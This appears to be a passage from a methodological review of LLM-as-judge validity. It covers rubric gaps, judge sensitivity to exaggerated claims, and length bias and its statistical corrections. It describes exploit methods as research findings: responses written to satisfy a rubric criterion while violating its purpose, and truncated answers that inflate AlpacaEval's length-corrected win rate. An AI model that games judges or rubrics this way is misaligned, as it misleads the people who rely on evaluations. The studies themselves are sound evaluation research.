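For some constructs, it is a mistake to treat human ratings as an instrument that can be wrong, as the discussion above does. If a company wants to know which of two answers its users prefer, the users can't be wrong, because there is no fact about their preference beyond their own judgment. The same is true of whether people find a joke offensive, an explanation clear or a voice irritating.

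For these constructs, the objection to the argument so far is correct. If the human ratings are the construct, r₁ is 1, the range has zero width, and the judge's correlation with the construct is its correlation with the humans. Agreement with a representative sample is then direct evidence that the judge's scores measure what they should. Even a tendency that would count as a bias elsewhere may belong in the scores. For example, if users prefer longer answers, a judge of user preference should favour longer answers too.

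Someone might extend the objection by saying that harmfulness and good legal reasoning are also human standards, and that nothing makes an argument good except the judgement of people who understand such arguments. This may well be true, but the ratings in a typical validation set are still not the construct. The number a student enters on a form is a fallible measure of a lawyer's considered judgement, because it can differ from what the lawyer would conclude after reading the whole file and hearing objections.

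A practical test is to ask whether everyone in the relevant population could be wrong. Users can't all be wrong about which answer they prefer, but they could all think a dose of paracetamol is safe when it can destroy someone's liver. Another test is to imagine what a rater would say after learning more. Someone who discovers that a charming answer was false may like it less from then on, but they did like it before. If they had rated the answer as accurate, they would say the rating had been a mistake.

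| Question for the rater | What could show that the ratings are wrong | Suitable raters |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer do users prefer? | A more representative sample of users | The users |
| Do members of this religious group find the joke offensive? | A more representative sample of the group | Members of the group |
| Does the reply agree with the user's account of a quarrel? | A closer reading of the reply | People trained to notice it |
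| What did the speaker mean? | The speaker's own explanation | The speaker, or people who know the context |
| Is the recommended dose safe? | Clinical evidence | People who look it up |

The question of what a speaker meant is easy to misclassify because interpretation feels subjective. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), trained raters and an LLM judge scored one-sentence interpretations of interviews with mathematics teachers. The judge broadly agreed with the raters about which models were better but diverged from them on non-literal and nuanced remarks. The raters had the full transcript, but only the teachers knew what they had meant. There are other questions that no reader of a transcript can answer, such as whether a model would have behaved differently if it hadn't suspected a test.

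Even when an evaluation is meant to measure human reactions, the raters and their situation have to match those the claim is about. Ratings from three crowd workers give a noisy estimate of what a million users prefer. Adding raters can reduce the noise, but it won't help if they come from the wrong population or situation. The lay raters in the emotional-support study were American adults reading about strangers' problems, so their helpfulness ratings are only indirect evidence of how the replies would feel to the person who wrote the post.

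Taking a majority vote can also discard part of what the ratings are meant to measure. If 30% of people find an answer offensive, the label "not offensive" matches the majority view but is a poor description of how people react. A judge of perceived offence should predict the 30%, and an evaluator can check this by comparing the judge's predicted percentages with the responses of a large sample of people.

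Many labels combine both kinds of construct. "Helpful" may mean that an answer felt helpful or that it solved the user's problem, and "harmful" may cover both an insult and a fatal drug dose. A judge can do well on one kind and badly on the other, as Llama 3.3 70B did in Norman and colleagues' comparison. Under a single "harmful" label, high agreement on insults could hide the fact that the judge misses most of the dangerous doses. A developer can avoid this by labelling the two separately, with the people who might be insulted rating the insults and a pharmacist checking the doses.

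## Construct underrepresentation: judges that miss part of what they should measure

A judge can agree closely with good labels and still ignore something important. Suppose a medical answer is acceptable only if it contains no false statements and includes every warning the patient needs. Clinicians label 400 answers and reject 112 of them, 100 because of a false statement and 12 only because a warning is missing. A judge that catches every false statement but never checks for missing warnings agrees with the clinicians on 388 answers, or 97%, with a kappa of 0.92.

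The developer then trains a new model that makes fewer false statements but leaves out more warnings. False statements appear in 5% of its answers, and another 20% are unacceptable only because a warning is missing. The judge's rejection rate falls from 25% to 5%, while the clinicians' rate would fall only from 28% to 25%.

If a judge ignores one quality but is right about everything else, its agreement is 1 − q, where q is the share of answers whose label depends only on that quality. In the example, q is 3%. q can be small because the quality rarely varies in the validation set, or because it varies together with something the judge detects. If models leave out warnings mostly in answers that also contain false statements, the judge rejects those answers anyway. A third of the answers could then lack a warning with almost no effect on agreement.

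Messick called this construct underrepresentation. It can happen because the rubric leaves something out, the judge answers a different question from the one the evaluator cares about, or the judge's scores don't reflect something in the rubric.

### Criteria missing from the rubric

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) compared human-written and model-written rubrics on 1,147 pairs of responses. In one example, a user wanted Java code that would convert database queries from SQL to MongoDB and "handle all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human rubric, which people wrote without seeing any responses, required an answer to admit this and define which queries its code supported. The model's rubric required a particular software library and treated "all cases" as a condition to meet. One response claimed to handle everything but converted only some queries. The other admitted the problem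 and offered code for a limited set. People preferred the honest response, but the judge using the model's rubric preferred the other.

In another case, a user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewarded a response that asked for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred a response that assumed 3%.

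Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. The missing criteria affected verdicts most on safety. Gemini 3 Flash, using rubrics it wrote itself, picked the better response in only 25% to 29% of the safety pairs, well below the 50% expected by chance. With human rubrics, which covered when a model should refuse, it was right about 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that would mislead a superficial judge, so its accuracy would probably be higher on ordinary responses.

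GPT-5.6, a newer model, did better on a different task when Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, had it write rubrics for due diligence, the checking of documents before a business deal. Rubrics written in response to a single request included, on average, 78% of the criteria in rubrics by senior practitioners, but only 66% for a review of corporate governance. A judge using that governance rubric would not be told to check about a third of what the experts considered necessary. The study had only four test tasks, and GPT-5.6 also decided which criteria matched.

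A more elaborate method recovered 88% of the experts' criteria, but it produced 336 to 478 candidate criteria per task, while the experts had 58 to 73. When an automatic ranking reduced the candidates to 60, coverage fell to 35% because the ranking left out many of the matching criteria. Sixty well-chosen candidates could have covered the full 88%.

Human raters who followed the model's rubric for the database question would also have marked down the honest response, so comparing their scores with the judge's wouldn't have revealed the missing criterion.

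Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, looked for problems in rubrics themselves. In their example, a judge whose rubric simply calls for a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer might give a high score to a fluent reply that promises customers 60 days to return electronics when the shop's policy allows 30. Their audit covers whether the criteria are well formed, whether different judges give similar scores with them, whether they help predict human preferences, and how easily a bad response can exploit them. None of the six rubric sources they compared was best on all four.

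To measure exploitability, Roy and colleagues had one model write responses that would score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. An attempt succeeded if the judge gave it at least 7 out of 10 and another model confirmed the violation. These are the results for three of the methods, with agreement between judges measured by Krippendorff's alpha:

| Source of the rubrics | Agreement between judges | Successful attempts |
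|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 33% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 52% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 30% |

Judges agreed with each other about as well when using Inverse CAI's rubrics as when using AgentEval's, but bad responses fooled the judge much more often under Inverse CAI's. The exact percentages are uncertain, since human annotators upheld only about 73% of the violations that the checking model confirmed. Roy and colleagues also edited their own rubrics to close loopholes, which reduced the share of attempts that fooled the judge from 46% to 36% with almost no loss of agreement between judges.

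To check whether criteria are well formed, the audit examines each one separately, for example to see whether it is unambiguous and covers a single behaviour. This check doesn't compare the whole rubric with an expert's list. A medical rubric could therefore pass with clear, precise criteria about false statements and none about warnings.

### A question that differs from the construct

A judge given a clear rubric can still measure something slightly different from what the human ratings measured. Chehbouni and colleagues found this in studies that used SummEval, a popular collection of human-rated news summaries. The original annotators rated fluency, defined as whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical, from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries. One later study gave its judge a different definition and a scale from 1 to 3. Another gave no definition and asked for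 either a preference between two summaries or a score from 1 to 10. Any of these judges' scores might correlate with the original ratings, but the correlation wouldn't show that the scores and ratings measured the same thing.

In other cases the mismatch can change a study's conclusion. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which three AI agents (a planner, a booking agent and an advisor) planned a trip together. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong city, such as Lisbon instead of Barcelona. In some trials the agents exchanged no messages, and in others each agent received everything the other two wrote.

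The judge, GPT-4o mini, received six correct facts about the trip and listed those that an agent's output contradicted. Its instructions were to count any incompatible statement as a contradiction. The study called the average share of flagged facts the hallucination rate. This rate rose from 0.289 without messages to 0.554 with them, which Rodrigues originally took as evidence that one agent's errors had spread to the others.

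But an agent that receives a teammate's error can also point it out. If the planner writes that "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona", the planner has the right city, but the judge still flags the sentence because it mentions a destination that conflicts with the facts.

Rodrigues then had GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B label each of the six facts in 1,832 saved outputs. They recorded whether the agent asserted a wrong value itself, attributed a wrong value to another source, gave the correct value or didn't address the fact. The original question counts the first two labels together:

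mentions of wrong values = assertions + attributions

In the main comparison, where all the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the majority labels gave these average rates:

| Wrong values | No messages | All messages shared | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserted | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |
| Attributed to another source | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |
| Mentioned in either way | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 |

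The three judges' labels reproduced most of the original increase when Rodrigues counted every mention, but they showed no increase when Rodrigues counted only assertions (95% confidence interval for the change, −0.046 to 0.004). In the 50 outputs where the planner or advisor had seen the booking agent's messages, the majority of judges labeled 49 as attributing the wrong city to another source, one as giving only the correct city, and none as asserting the wrong city.

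The original question could raise the rate by up to about 0.208 without any errors spreading. The planner and advisor wrote five of every eight scored outputs, and the wrong city affected two of the six facts, the destination and the airport. If they reported both errors in every output, the rate would rise by 5/8 × 2/6. Their reports of these two errors actually raised it by 0.204.

Human raters given the same instructions would probably have flagged the planner's sentence too. With either kind of rater, a team that caught every mistake would score worse than one that ignored its messages.

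The corrected result is less certain than the finding that the question mattered. It comes from only ten trials with shared messages, and no human has yet checked the new labels. The agents' prompts also told them to point out conflicts. In 40 new trials per condition, the change in assertions was −0.051 when two Claude judges both had to find an assertion and +0.016 when either one was enough. With agents based on Llama, 2 of the 40 outputs from the planner and advisor asserted the wrong city. Some errors may therefore spread, but far fewer than the original increase suggested.

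Noticing that the original question was wrong was harder than correcting it. Asking whether an agent asserts a value takes one request per output, the same as asking whether the output contradicts a fact, and the whole relabelling cost $2.71.

### Qualities the judge doesn't respond to

A judge may also disregard part of a rubric even when it has the right question and the rubric is complete. In one RubricBench case, the human rubric required a complete replacement for a function in a user's program. The judge noted that one response failed this requirement, but still preferred it for its better explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that judges often let a response's other strengths make up for failing essential criteria.

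Chehbouni and colleagues argue in a position paper that researchers adopted LLM judges before establishing that they were reliable or valid. They cite research in which judges relied on their own interpretations of criteria instead of the definitions in the prompt, and confused separate qualities such as fluency and relevance. A judge might give a fluent summary a high score for relevance even though it left out the main event. The judge could still agree with human relevance ratings on most summaries, because good writers tend to produce summaries that are both fluent and relevant.

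One way to find out whether a judge responds to a quality is to change that quality and leave everything else alone. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, did this for one construct, whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. They measured two properties. If J(x) is the judge's verdict on a text x, and T is an edit:

Invariance: S = P[J(Tx) = J(x)], for edits that don't change the correct verdict

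Sensitivity: R = P[J(Tx) ≠ J(x)], for edits that do

A good judge has both a high S and a high R. A useless judge can still have a perfect value for one of them. A judge that calls every claim justified never changes its verdict, so its S is 1 and its R is 0, while a judge that changes its verdict after every edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. Neither value limits the other. Suppose a judge keeps its verdict with probability s after an edit that shouldn't matter and changes it with probability r after one that should. No edit belongs to both groups, so s and r can be set separately to anything from 0 to 1.

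Evidence that a judge ignores formatting and word order therefore isn't evidence that it notices exaggeration. A high R isn't enough evidence of this either, because R counts every change of verdict, including random ones.

Evaluators who turn a judge's numerical scores into verdicts can often raise S by moving the cut-off, but this lowers R. Chen and colleagues therefore asked all seven judges for scores and compared the judges at cut-offs where S was at least 0.90.

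The edits that should change the verdict were of two kinds. Scope edits widen the range of situations that a claim covers, and strength edits make it more definite about the same situations. Here is how they would change a sentence based on one in the paper, if the evidence supports only the original:

| Edit | Sentence | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | The method may improve performance in this basin. | Justified |
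| Word order | In this basin, the method may improve performance. | Justified |
| Scope | The method may improve performance in all basins. | Goes too far |
| Strength | The method improves performance in this basin. | Goes too far |

The scope edit extends the claim to basins that nobody studied. The strength edit keeps the claim about one basin but removes "may", so it states a possibility as a fact.

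Three people independently labelled 478 pairs of original and edited sentences. They saw the evidence but weren't told which sentence was the original, and decided which of the two, if either, claimed more than the evidence supported. The annotators agreed on 85% of pairwise comparisons, and did about equally well on scope and strength. Chen and colleagues kept only the edits that most annotators judged to have the intended effect, which left 116 scope edits, 130 strength edits and 96 control edits that shouldn't change the verdict.

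On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the control edits (S = 0.945) but changed it after only 31.9% of the exaggerations, which should have mattered (R = 0.319). They changed their verdicts about six times as often after exaggerations as after control edits, so they were responding to the construct to some extent. But they missed about two-thirds of the exaggerations.

Sensitivity was 0.383 for scope edits and 0.262 for strength edits. All seven judges were more sensitive to scope edits, though for one the difference was only 0.003. Sensitivity also varied within each group. The judges detected changes such as "some" to "all" 44.5% of the time and the removal of a hedge such as "may" only 21% of the time. But they detected the removal of a stated condition, which counts as a strength edit, more often than they detected two of the four kinds of scope edit.

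If an evaluator used one of these judges to compare two models' summaries of research, and one model tended to drop the word "may", the judge would miss most of those errors. Measuring agreement with human raters would reveal this only if the validation set contained enough claims whose only error was a missing "may". Chen and colleagues found that simple surface features could predict many of the labels in public validation sets, so a judge may agree closely with those labels and still miss these errors.

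These figures cover one construct and seven judges, so they don't show how often LLM judges in general miss what they should measure. None of the judges, which included Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, was its developer's strongest model. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an R of 0.561, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, had 0.093. When Haiku scored a sentence again, it gave the same score only 41% of the time. But it changed only about 8% of its verdicts after control edits, so random changes can't explain most of its sensitivity.

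The invariance figure may also be too favourable. Chen and colleagues excluded two kinds of control edit, both of which made sentences longer, because the annotators couldn't agree on whether the claims had changed. The remaining controls altered formatting, register and word order, so the average S of 0.945 doesn't include a test of padding.

The comparison with people is also somewhat unfair to the judges, because the annotators saw both versions together, which makes a missing "may" easy to spot, while the judges' verdicts came from scores for individual sentences. Chen and colleagues don't report an R for people who scored the sentences one at a time, some of whom might also have missed the change. If so, the judges would compare better with human raters, but their verdicts on exaggerated claims would be no more accurate.

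### Better rubrics and stronger judges

A defender of LLM judges can reply that these are faults of poor rubrics and weak models, and that both are improving. Splitting a vague quality into narrow questions gives a judge less room to substitute its own idea of the construct, and a stronger model should follow the questions more reliably. There is good evidence for the first part of this reply. These are the shares of RubricBench pairs on which three models chose the response that people preferred:

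| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40% | 47% | 73% |
| GPT-5.1 | 52% | 55% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57% | 60% | 83% |

Every model judged much better with a human rubric than with one it wrote itself. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro were better judges than GPT-4o mini, but they still gained 28 and 22 percentage points from human rubrics. Both models are about a year old, so this gap may have shrunk. GPT-5.6's 78% coverage in due diligence is encouraging, but the tasks and matching rules differ too much from RubricBench's to show a trend.

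Adding a rubric can make a judge less accurate. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, describes a study in which carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% to 42.9%. More careful methods look for omissions directly. *Rubricon* (2026) presents a system that writes responses to satisfy the current rubric, looks for remaining defects in them, and turns those defects into new criteria. For the medical rubric, it might write an answer that contains no false statements but also no warnings, identify the missing warnings as a dangerous defect, and add a criterion about them.

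Evidence on whether the strongest models are more sensitive judges is harder to interpret. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tested judges on decisions about whether records in different databases refer to the same thing. It flipped the label displayed with each decision and measured how far the judge's score moved. With the main prompt, the shifts were smallest for GPT-4o mini, larger for GPT-4o, and largest for Claude Opus 4.7 in every condition. For Opus, up to 99% of scores moved by more than two points.

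The researchers leave open whether this is a fault. Flipping the label on a correct decision makes it wrong, so a judge that understood the task should change its score, but a judge that relied too heavily on the label might change it too. The larger shifts therefore don't prove that Opus is better at noticing errors, but they are evidence against the idea that strong judges are generally unresponsive.

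Using a stronger judge doesn't fix a badly chosen question. Rodrigues repeated the travel experiment with Claude Opus 5.5 as all three agents, in 16 trials per condition, and had Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 judge the outputs. According to the Opus judge, sharing messages reduced the rate of asserted errors from 0.156 to 0.018 but raised the rate of mentioned errors from 0.345 to 0.573. The Fable judge's labels showed the same pattern. An evaluator who used the original question would have concluded that sharing messages made the team much less accurate, even though by these labels the team had nearly stopped asserting false information.

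Models used to search for gaps in a rubric or test set may dismiss the same things that judges overlook. In an early version of their experiment, Chen and colleagues used a model to check whether each edit had really widened a claim. It rejected all 12 strength edits that had passed the other checks, each time noting the change but describing it as unimportant. With that filter, the experiment would have left out the strength edits that were hardest for a model to recognise, and the judges would have looked more sensitive than they were.

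## Length and surface form as rival explanations of agreement

A judge and human raters can also agree because they share a preference unrelated to quality. Length is the most studied example. In essay scoring, word count alone agreed with human graders almost as well as e-rater did. An evaluator validating an LLM judge needs to rule out length as the explanation for its agreement with human raters.

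### A correlation of 0.64 with nothing behind it

Suppose clinicians and an LLM judge each score 400 medical answers. Both tend to give longer answers higher scores, with a correlation of 0.8 between score and length for each. The correlation between the judge's scores and the clinicians' is 0.64. Many evaluators would accept that figure, which is slightly below the median of 0.69 in the review of medical studies described earlier.

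A partial correlation measures how closely two sets of scores are related once the part of each that length predicts has been removed:

r(JH·L) = [r(JH) − r(JL) · r(HL)] / √[(1 − r(JL)²)(1 − r(HL)²)]

J stands for the judge's scores, H for the human scores and L for length. Here the numerator is 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0. If the relationships are linear, the judge's scores don't help predict which of two equally long answers the clinicians would prefer. Word count alone would have predicted the clinicians' scores better than the judge did, because its correlation with them is 0.8 and the judge's is 0.64.

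If the judge's correlation with the clinicians had been 0.8 instead of 0.64, the partial correlation would have been 0.16/0.36, or 0.44. Something besides length would then explain part of their agreement. That could be a shared grasp of medicine or a shared preference for headings or a confident tone, because the calculation controls only for what the evaluator measured.

### Matching the labels without understanding the answers

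Chen and colleagues tested how well surface form alone could predict which answer in a pair has the "better" label in public validation sets for LLM judges. They trained three simple predictors, without the questions as input, on part of a validation set and tested them on the remaining pairs. The first predictor uses word count. The second uses ten measures, such as the number of line breaks, the share of digits and how often words like "may" and "always" occur. The third uses sequences of three to five characters.

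| Validation set | Source of the labels | Pairs matched by a surface-only predictor |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Chosen when the pair was built | 62.4% |
| RewardBench | Chosen when the pair was built | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | Chosen when the pair was built | 54.7% |

Guessing would give 50%. On MT-Bench, the surface-only predictor gets about halfway from there to GPT-4's 85% agreement with human voters. (This comparison is rough, because the two figures don't cover exactly the same votes.)

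However, surface form can't account for all of GPT-4's agreement. Even if GPT-4 was right on every pair the predictor got right, it must also have been right on about 54% of the pairs the predictor got wrong. A judge that copied the predictor would have been right on none of these pairs. Evaluators could report a judge's agreement on them separately, which would be more informative than the overall figure.

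The predictor also had an advantage over most LLM judges because it learned from the labels. When Chen and colleagues trained a surface-only predictor on one set and tested it on another, its kappa was 0.16 in one case and 0.11 in the other, far lower than within a single set. Much of its success within a set must therefore come from quirks of that set, which a judge that had never seen the labels couldn't exploit. Character sequences also carry some content (a predictor can learn that "sorry" tends to mark a refusal), so the 67.4% shouldn't be attributed to length alone.

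The effect of length is easier to isolate on RewardBench. According to Chen and colleagues, its makers tried to stop judges from scoring well by picking the longer answer, so they required the better answer to be no longer than the worse one. The released set doesn't fully follow this rule, since the better answer is longer in 40.3% of pairs. But a judge that always picked the shorter answer would be right on the other 59.7%, so RewardBench gives an advantage to judges that favor shorter answers.

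RM-Bench does best because it presents each pair of answers at three levels of style, so elaborate writing is about as common among the wrong answers as among the right ones. Length and heavy formatting therefore do little to predict which answer is correct. This works better than a rule about which answer may be longer, because it keeps both elaborate and plain style from indicating correctness.

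At the other extreme, the predictor matched 99.6% of the labels in a set built by some of the same researchers, where each label came directly from how the text had been generated. A developer could create a similar problem by asking a model for one careful and one careless answer to each question, then labelling the careful ones "better". If the careful answers were also shorter, a judge could score almost perfectly by picking the shorter answer. Even if all the labels were correct, agreement with them would be almost no evidence that the judge can recognize careful work.

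### Validation power

Chen and colleagues turn this into a measure of the validation set itself, which they call validation power:

validation power = human agreement with the labels − the best surface-only predictor's agreement with the labels

If the gap is near zero, an evaluator can't tell whether a judge understands the answers, even if it agrees with humans as often as they agree with each other. The wider the gap, the more of a judge's agreement has to come from something other than surface form. The audit doesn't give the validation power of the public sets because it has no figures for agreement between humans on them. For MT-Bench, the 81% agreement between humans in the original study would put validation power at roughly 14 percentage points.

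Validation power also depends on whether the predictor sees answers singly or in pairs. Suppose the better answer in each pair is always 20 words longer than the worse one, but answers range from 50 to 1,000 words depending on the question. A predictor that sees both answers can be right every time, but the length of a single answer is almost no help in predicting its label. Length can also work better on single answers. If raters accept every answer over 300 words and reject the rest, length predicts each answer's label perfectly but can't separate two answers of the same length. Evaluators should therefore calculate validation power in the format the judge will use.

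On the public sets, the format matters less than Chen and colleagues suggest. They contrast MT-Bench's 0.30 for single answers with its 67.4% for pairs, but only the first figure is corrected for chance. On the corrected scale, MT-Bench rises from 0.30 for single answers to 0.35 for pairs. RewardBench 2 also rises, from 0.20 to 0.25, but RewardBench falls from 0.30 to 0.25 and RM-Bench from 0.22 to 0.10. MT-Bench was already close to the leakiest set when the predictor saw answers singly, so it doesn't go from the cleanest to the leakiest, contrary to their report.

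Its position there is still surprising, because Chen and colleagues had expected human votes to be harder to predict from surface form than labels assigned when a pair was built. They suggest that either their theory is incomplete or people's preferences on open-ended questions are largely preferences for length, but say they can't tell which.

### A verbosity bias below 0.011

Norman and colleagues seem to have found that the length of an answer hardly matters to the verdicts of LLM judges. For each of their 21 judges, they correlated the difference in the two answers' lengths with the judge's verdicts on MT-Bench. Every correlation was below 0.011, and 17 were below 0.005. They conclude that evaluators who use standard pairwise rubrics no longer need to make length bias their first concern, though they warn that they tested only one rubric and one measure of the bias.

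Chen and colleagues point out that both findings can be true, because the audit tests whether surface form predicts the human votes, while the correlation measures whether length predicts the judges' verdicts. People could favour longer answers even if the judges ignored length.

But the judges agreed with 79% to 85% of the human votes that weren't ties, which limits how much the two can differ. Suppose the human votes had a correlation of 0.3 with the difference in length. If a judge agreed with 85% of them and its disagreements were unrelated to length, its verdicts would have a correlation of about 0.2 with the length difference. For the true correlation to be below 0.011, either the human votes barely depend on length and the surface-only predictor relied on something else, or each judge's disagreements almost exactly cancel the length preference in the human votes. The second explanation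 is hard to believe because it would have to hold for all 21 judges.

The calculation may also have hidden the bias. Norman and colleagues showed the judges each pair in both orders. A judge that always picks the longer answer would pick the first when a 300-word answer comes before a 100-word answer, and the second when they swap places. If the analyst records the length difference as +200 and then −200, it correlates strongly with the verdicts. If the analyst records it as +200 both times, the two verdicts cancel out and the correlation is zero, even though the judge considers only length. The paper's definition doesn't specify which method the researchers used.

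The reported correlations are small enough to be worth checking. With MT-Bench's 2,391 comparisons, a judge unaffected by length would typically show a correlation of 0.01 to 0.02 in either direction by chance. Most of the reported values are well below that, which is what cancellation would produce. This doesn't prove a mistake, but it makes the result weak grounds for ignoring length. Chen and colleagues' seven judges, which graded single sentences about science, had correlations with length of 0.025 to 0.114. These are still small, and sentences vary in length much less than chatbot answers do.

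The correlation between a judge's scores and answer length can't establish whether the judge is biased, even if it is calculated correctly. Suppose longer answers in a validation set are slightly worse, with a correlation of −0.3 between length and quality. A judge whose score is quality plus 0.3 times length (both standardized) would have a correlation of exactly zero with length, yet it would reward padding. A judge that scored only quality would have a correlation of −0.3 and might look biased against long answers. Likewise, a judge that was right about every pair in RewardBench would pick the shorter answer 59.7% of the time.

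An experiment like Zheng and colleagues' padded lists is better evidence of bias, because it changes the length and leaves the quality alone.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

When evaluators can't run such an experiment on every answer, they usually try to remove the effect of length statistically. The best-known example comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo compared a model's answer with a baseline answer also written by GPT-4 Turbo. The model's score was its win rate, the average probability that the judge preferred the model's answer.

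AlpacaEval's designers originally left length uncontrolled because human raters, like the LLM judge, tended to prefer longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, models could exploit this preference far more than they probably could have with human raters. Asking GPT-4 Turbo for "as much detail as possible" raised its win rate against its own normal answers from 50% to 64.3%, while asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

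Dubois and colleagues' correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

P(win) = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ]

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The first term is the difference in general strength between the model and the baseline. In the second term, d is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference in length has little more effect than a large one. The last term accounts for the difficulty of each instruction.

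The corrected win rate is the average predicted probability of winning over all the instructions, with the length term set to zero. For example, suppose a model is as strong as the baseline, the length coefficient φ is 1, and the model's answers are always one standard deviation longer. With the length term, the regression predicts a 68% chance of winning each comparison, since tanh(1) is 0.76 and logistic(0.76) is 0.68. Without it, the predicted chance falls to 50%.

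The correction made the scores much harder to change with a prompt:

| Model | Raw win rate, concise to detailed | Corrected win rate, concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |

Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points by being more detailed. The regression may have missed part of the judge's length preference, or the detailed answers may really have been better, and we can't tell which from win rates alone.

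The correction also created a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters and left whole only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to the answers' short length, so the corrected win rate was 25.9%, compared with 3.7% before correction. Limiting how much the regression could attribute to length lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%.

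### Defending a correction by agreement

Dubois and colleagues also defended the corrected scores by comparing them with human votes. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. With so few models, the increase could be partly luck (p = 0.07). If it is real, it would show that the judge's preference for length had differed from the voters' and that removing it brought the two rankings closer together. But the voters may like length too, so closer agreement with them wouldn't establish that the corrected scores measure quality.

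Choosing the length correction that agrees best with human votes can leave some of the judge's bias in place. Suppose quality and length are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the voters' scores are quality plus 0.5 times length, and the judge's are quality plus 1.5 times length. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.87. Removing all of the judge's preference for length raises it to 0.89, but removing only two-thirds raises it to 1.00, because the judge then has the same bias as the voters. Dubois and colleagues acknowledged the weakness of human votes as a standard, calling Chatbot Arena a "silver standard" and noting that internet users may focus on surface features.

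Later in 2024, Chatbot Arena's operators began to correct the human votes themselves. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method, which they call style control. Chatbot Arena ranks models with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each one a strength β that predicts how often it wins. Style control adds differences in style:

P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

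The first z is the difference in length divided by the two answers' total length. On this scale, the difference between 20 and 40 tokens (words or parts of words) is 0.33, while the difference between 500 and 520 is 0.02. The other z's cover headings, bold text and lists. Each γ measures how much one of these features sways voters, and ranking the models by their β's then compares them as though their answers had the same style.

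Length mattered much more than any of the formatting features. With style control, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose considerably. So the ranking used as the standard for AlpacaEval's correction itself changed noticeably when its operators controlled for length and formatting.

### What public rankings use now

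Public rankings have kept this kind of regression and added to it. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended style control to emojis and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a 2025 ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and how long the answer took to load. In May 2026, Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) found two more biases in votes from a new kind of comparison that interrupts an ordinary chat, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Users favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had already been talking to, so Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

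The right correction can differ between tasks. In August 2025, the operators switched their ranking of search systems back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model because style affected votes on search answers differently and they wanted to study this first. That precaution is sensible, since a search answer may be longer because it reports more of what the system found.

Arena has also started to replace some human votes with AutoEval, a system launched in July 2026. It uses a reward model, a model trained to predict which answer people will prefer. Arena trained one on votes up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on models released later. The resulting scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with scores from live votes. Because these models were new, this is good evidence that AutoEval can predict how Arena's users will rank a model. But a reward model trained on votes learns the voters'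 preferences, including any preference for length, and a high correlation with more votes from the same users can't show how much of the ranking comes from that preference.

### When longer answers are better

A good objection to all these corrections is that complete answers are usually longer than incomplete ones, so a judge that prefers longer answers may be responding to their content. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this and give the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better.

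Length can be related to the scores in two different ways:

- **Length as a confounder:** judge's score ← length → human score
- **Length as a consequence:** judge's score ← completeness → human score, and completeness → length

Controlling for length removes a false source of agreement if the human rater and the LLM judge both reward length itself. But if both reward completeness rather than length, and more complete answers tend to be longer, it removes part of what they correctly agree on.

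How much it removes depends on how closely length follows completeness. Suppose the judge's scores and the human scores each have a correlation of 0.8 with completeness and have nothing else in common. Their correlation with each other is 0.64, all of it from a shared grasp of quality. This is what happens to it when an evaluator controls for length:

| Correlation of length with completeness | Correlation of length with each rater's scores | Judge–human correlation after controlling for length |
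|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 |

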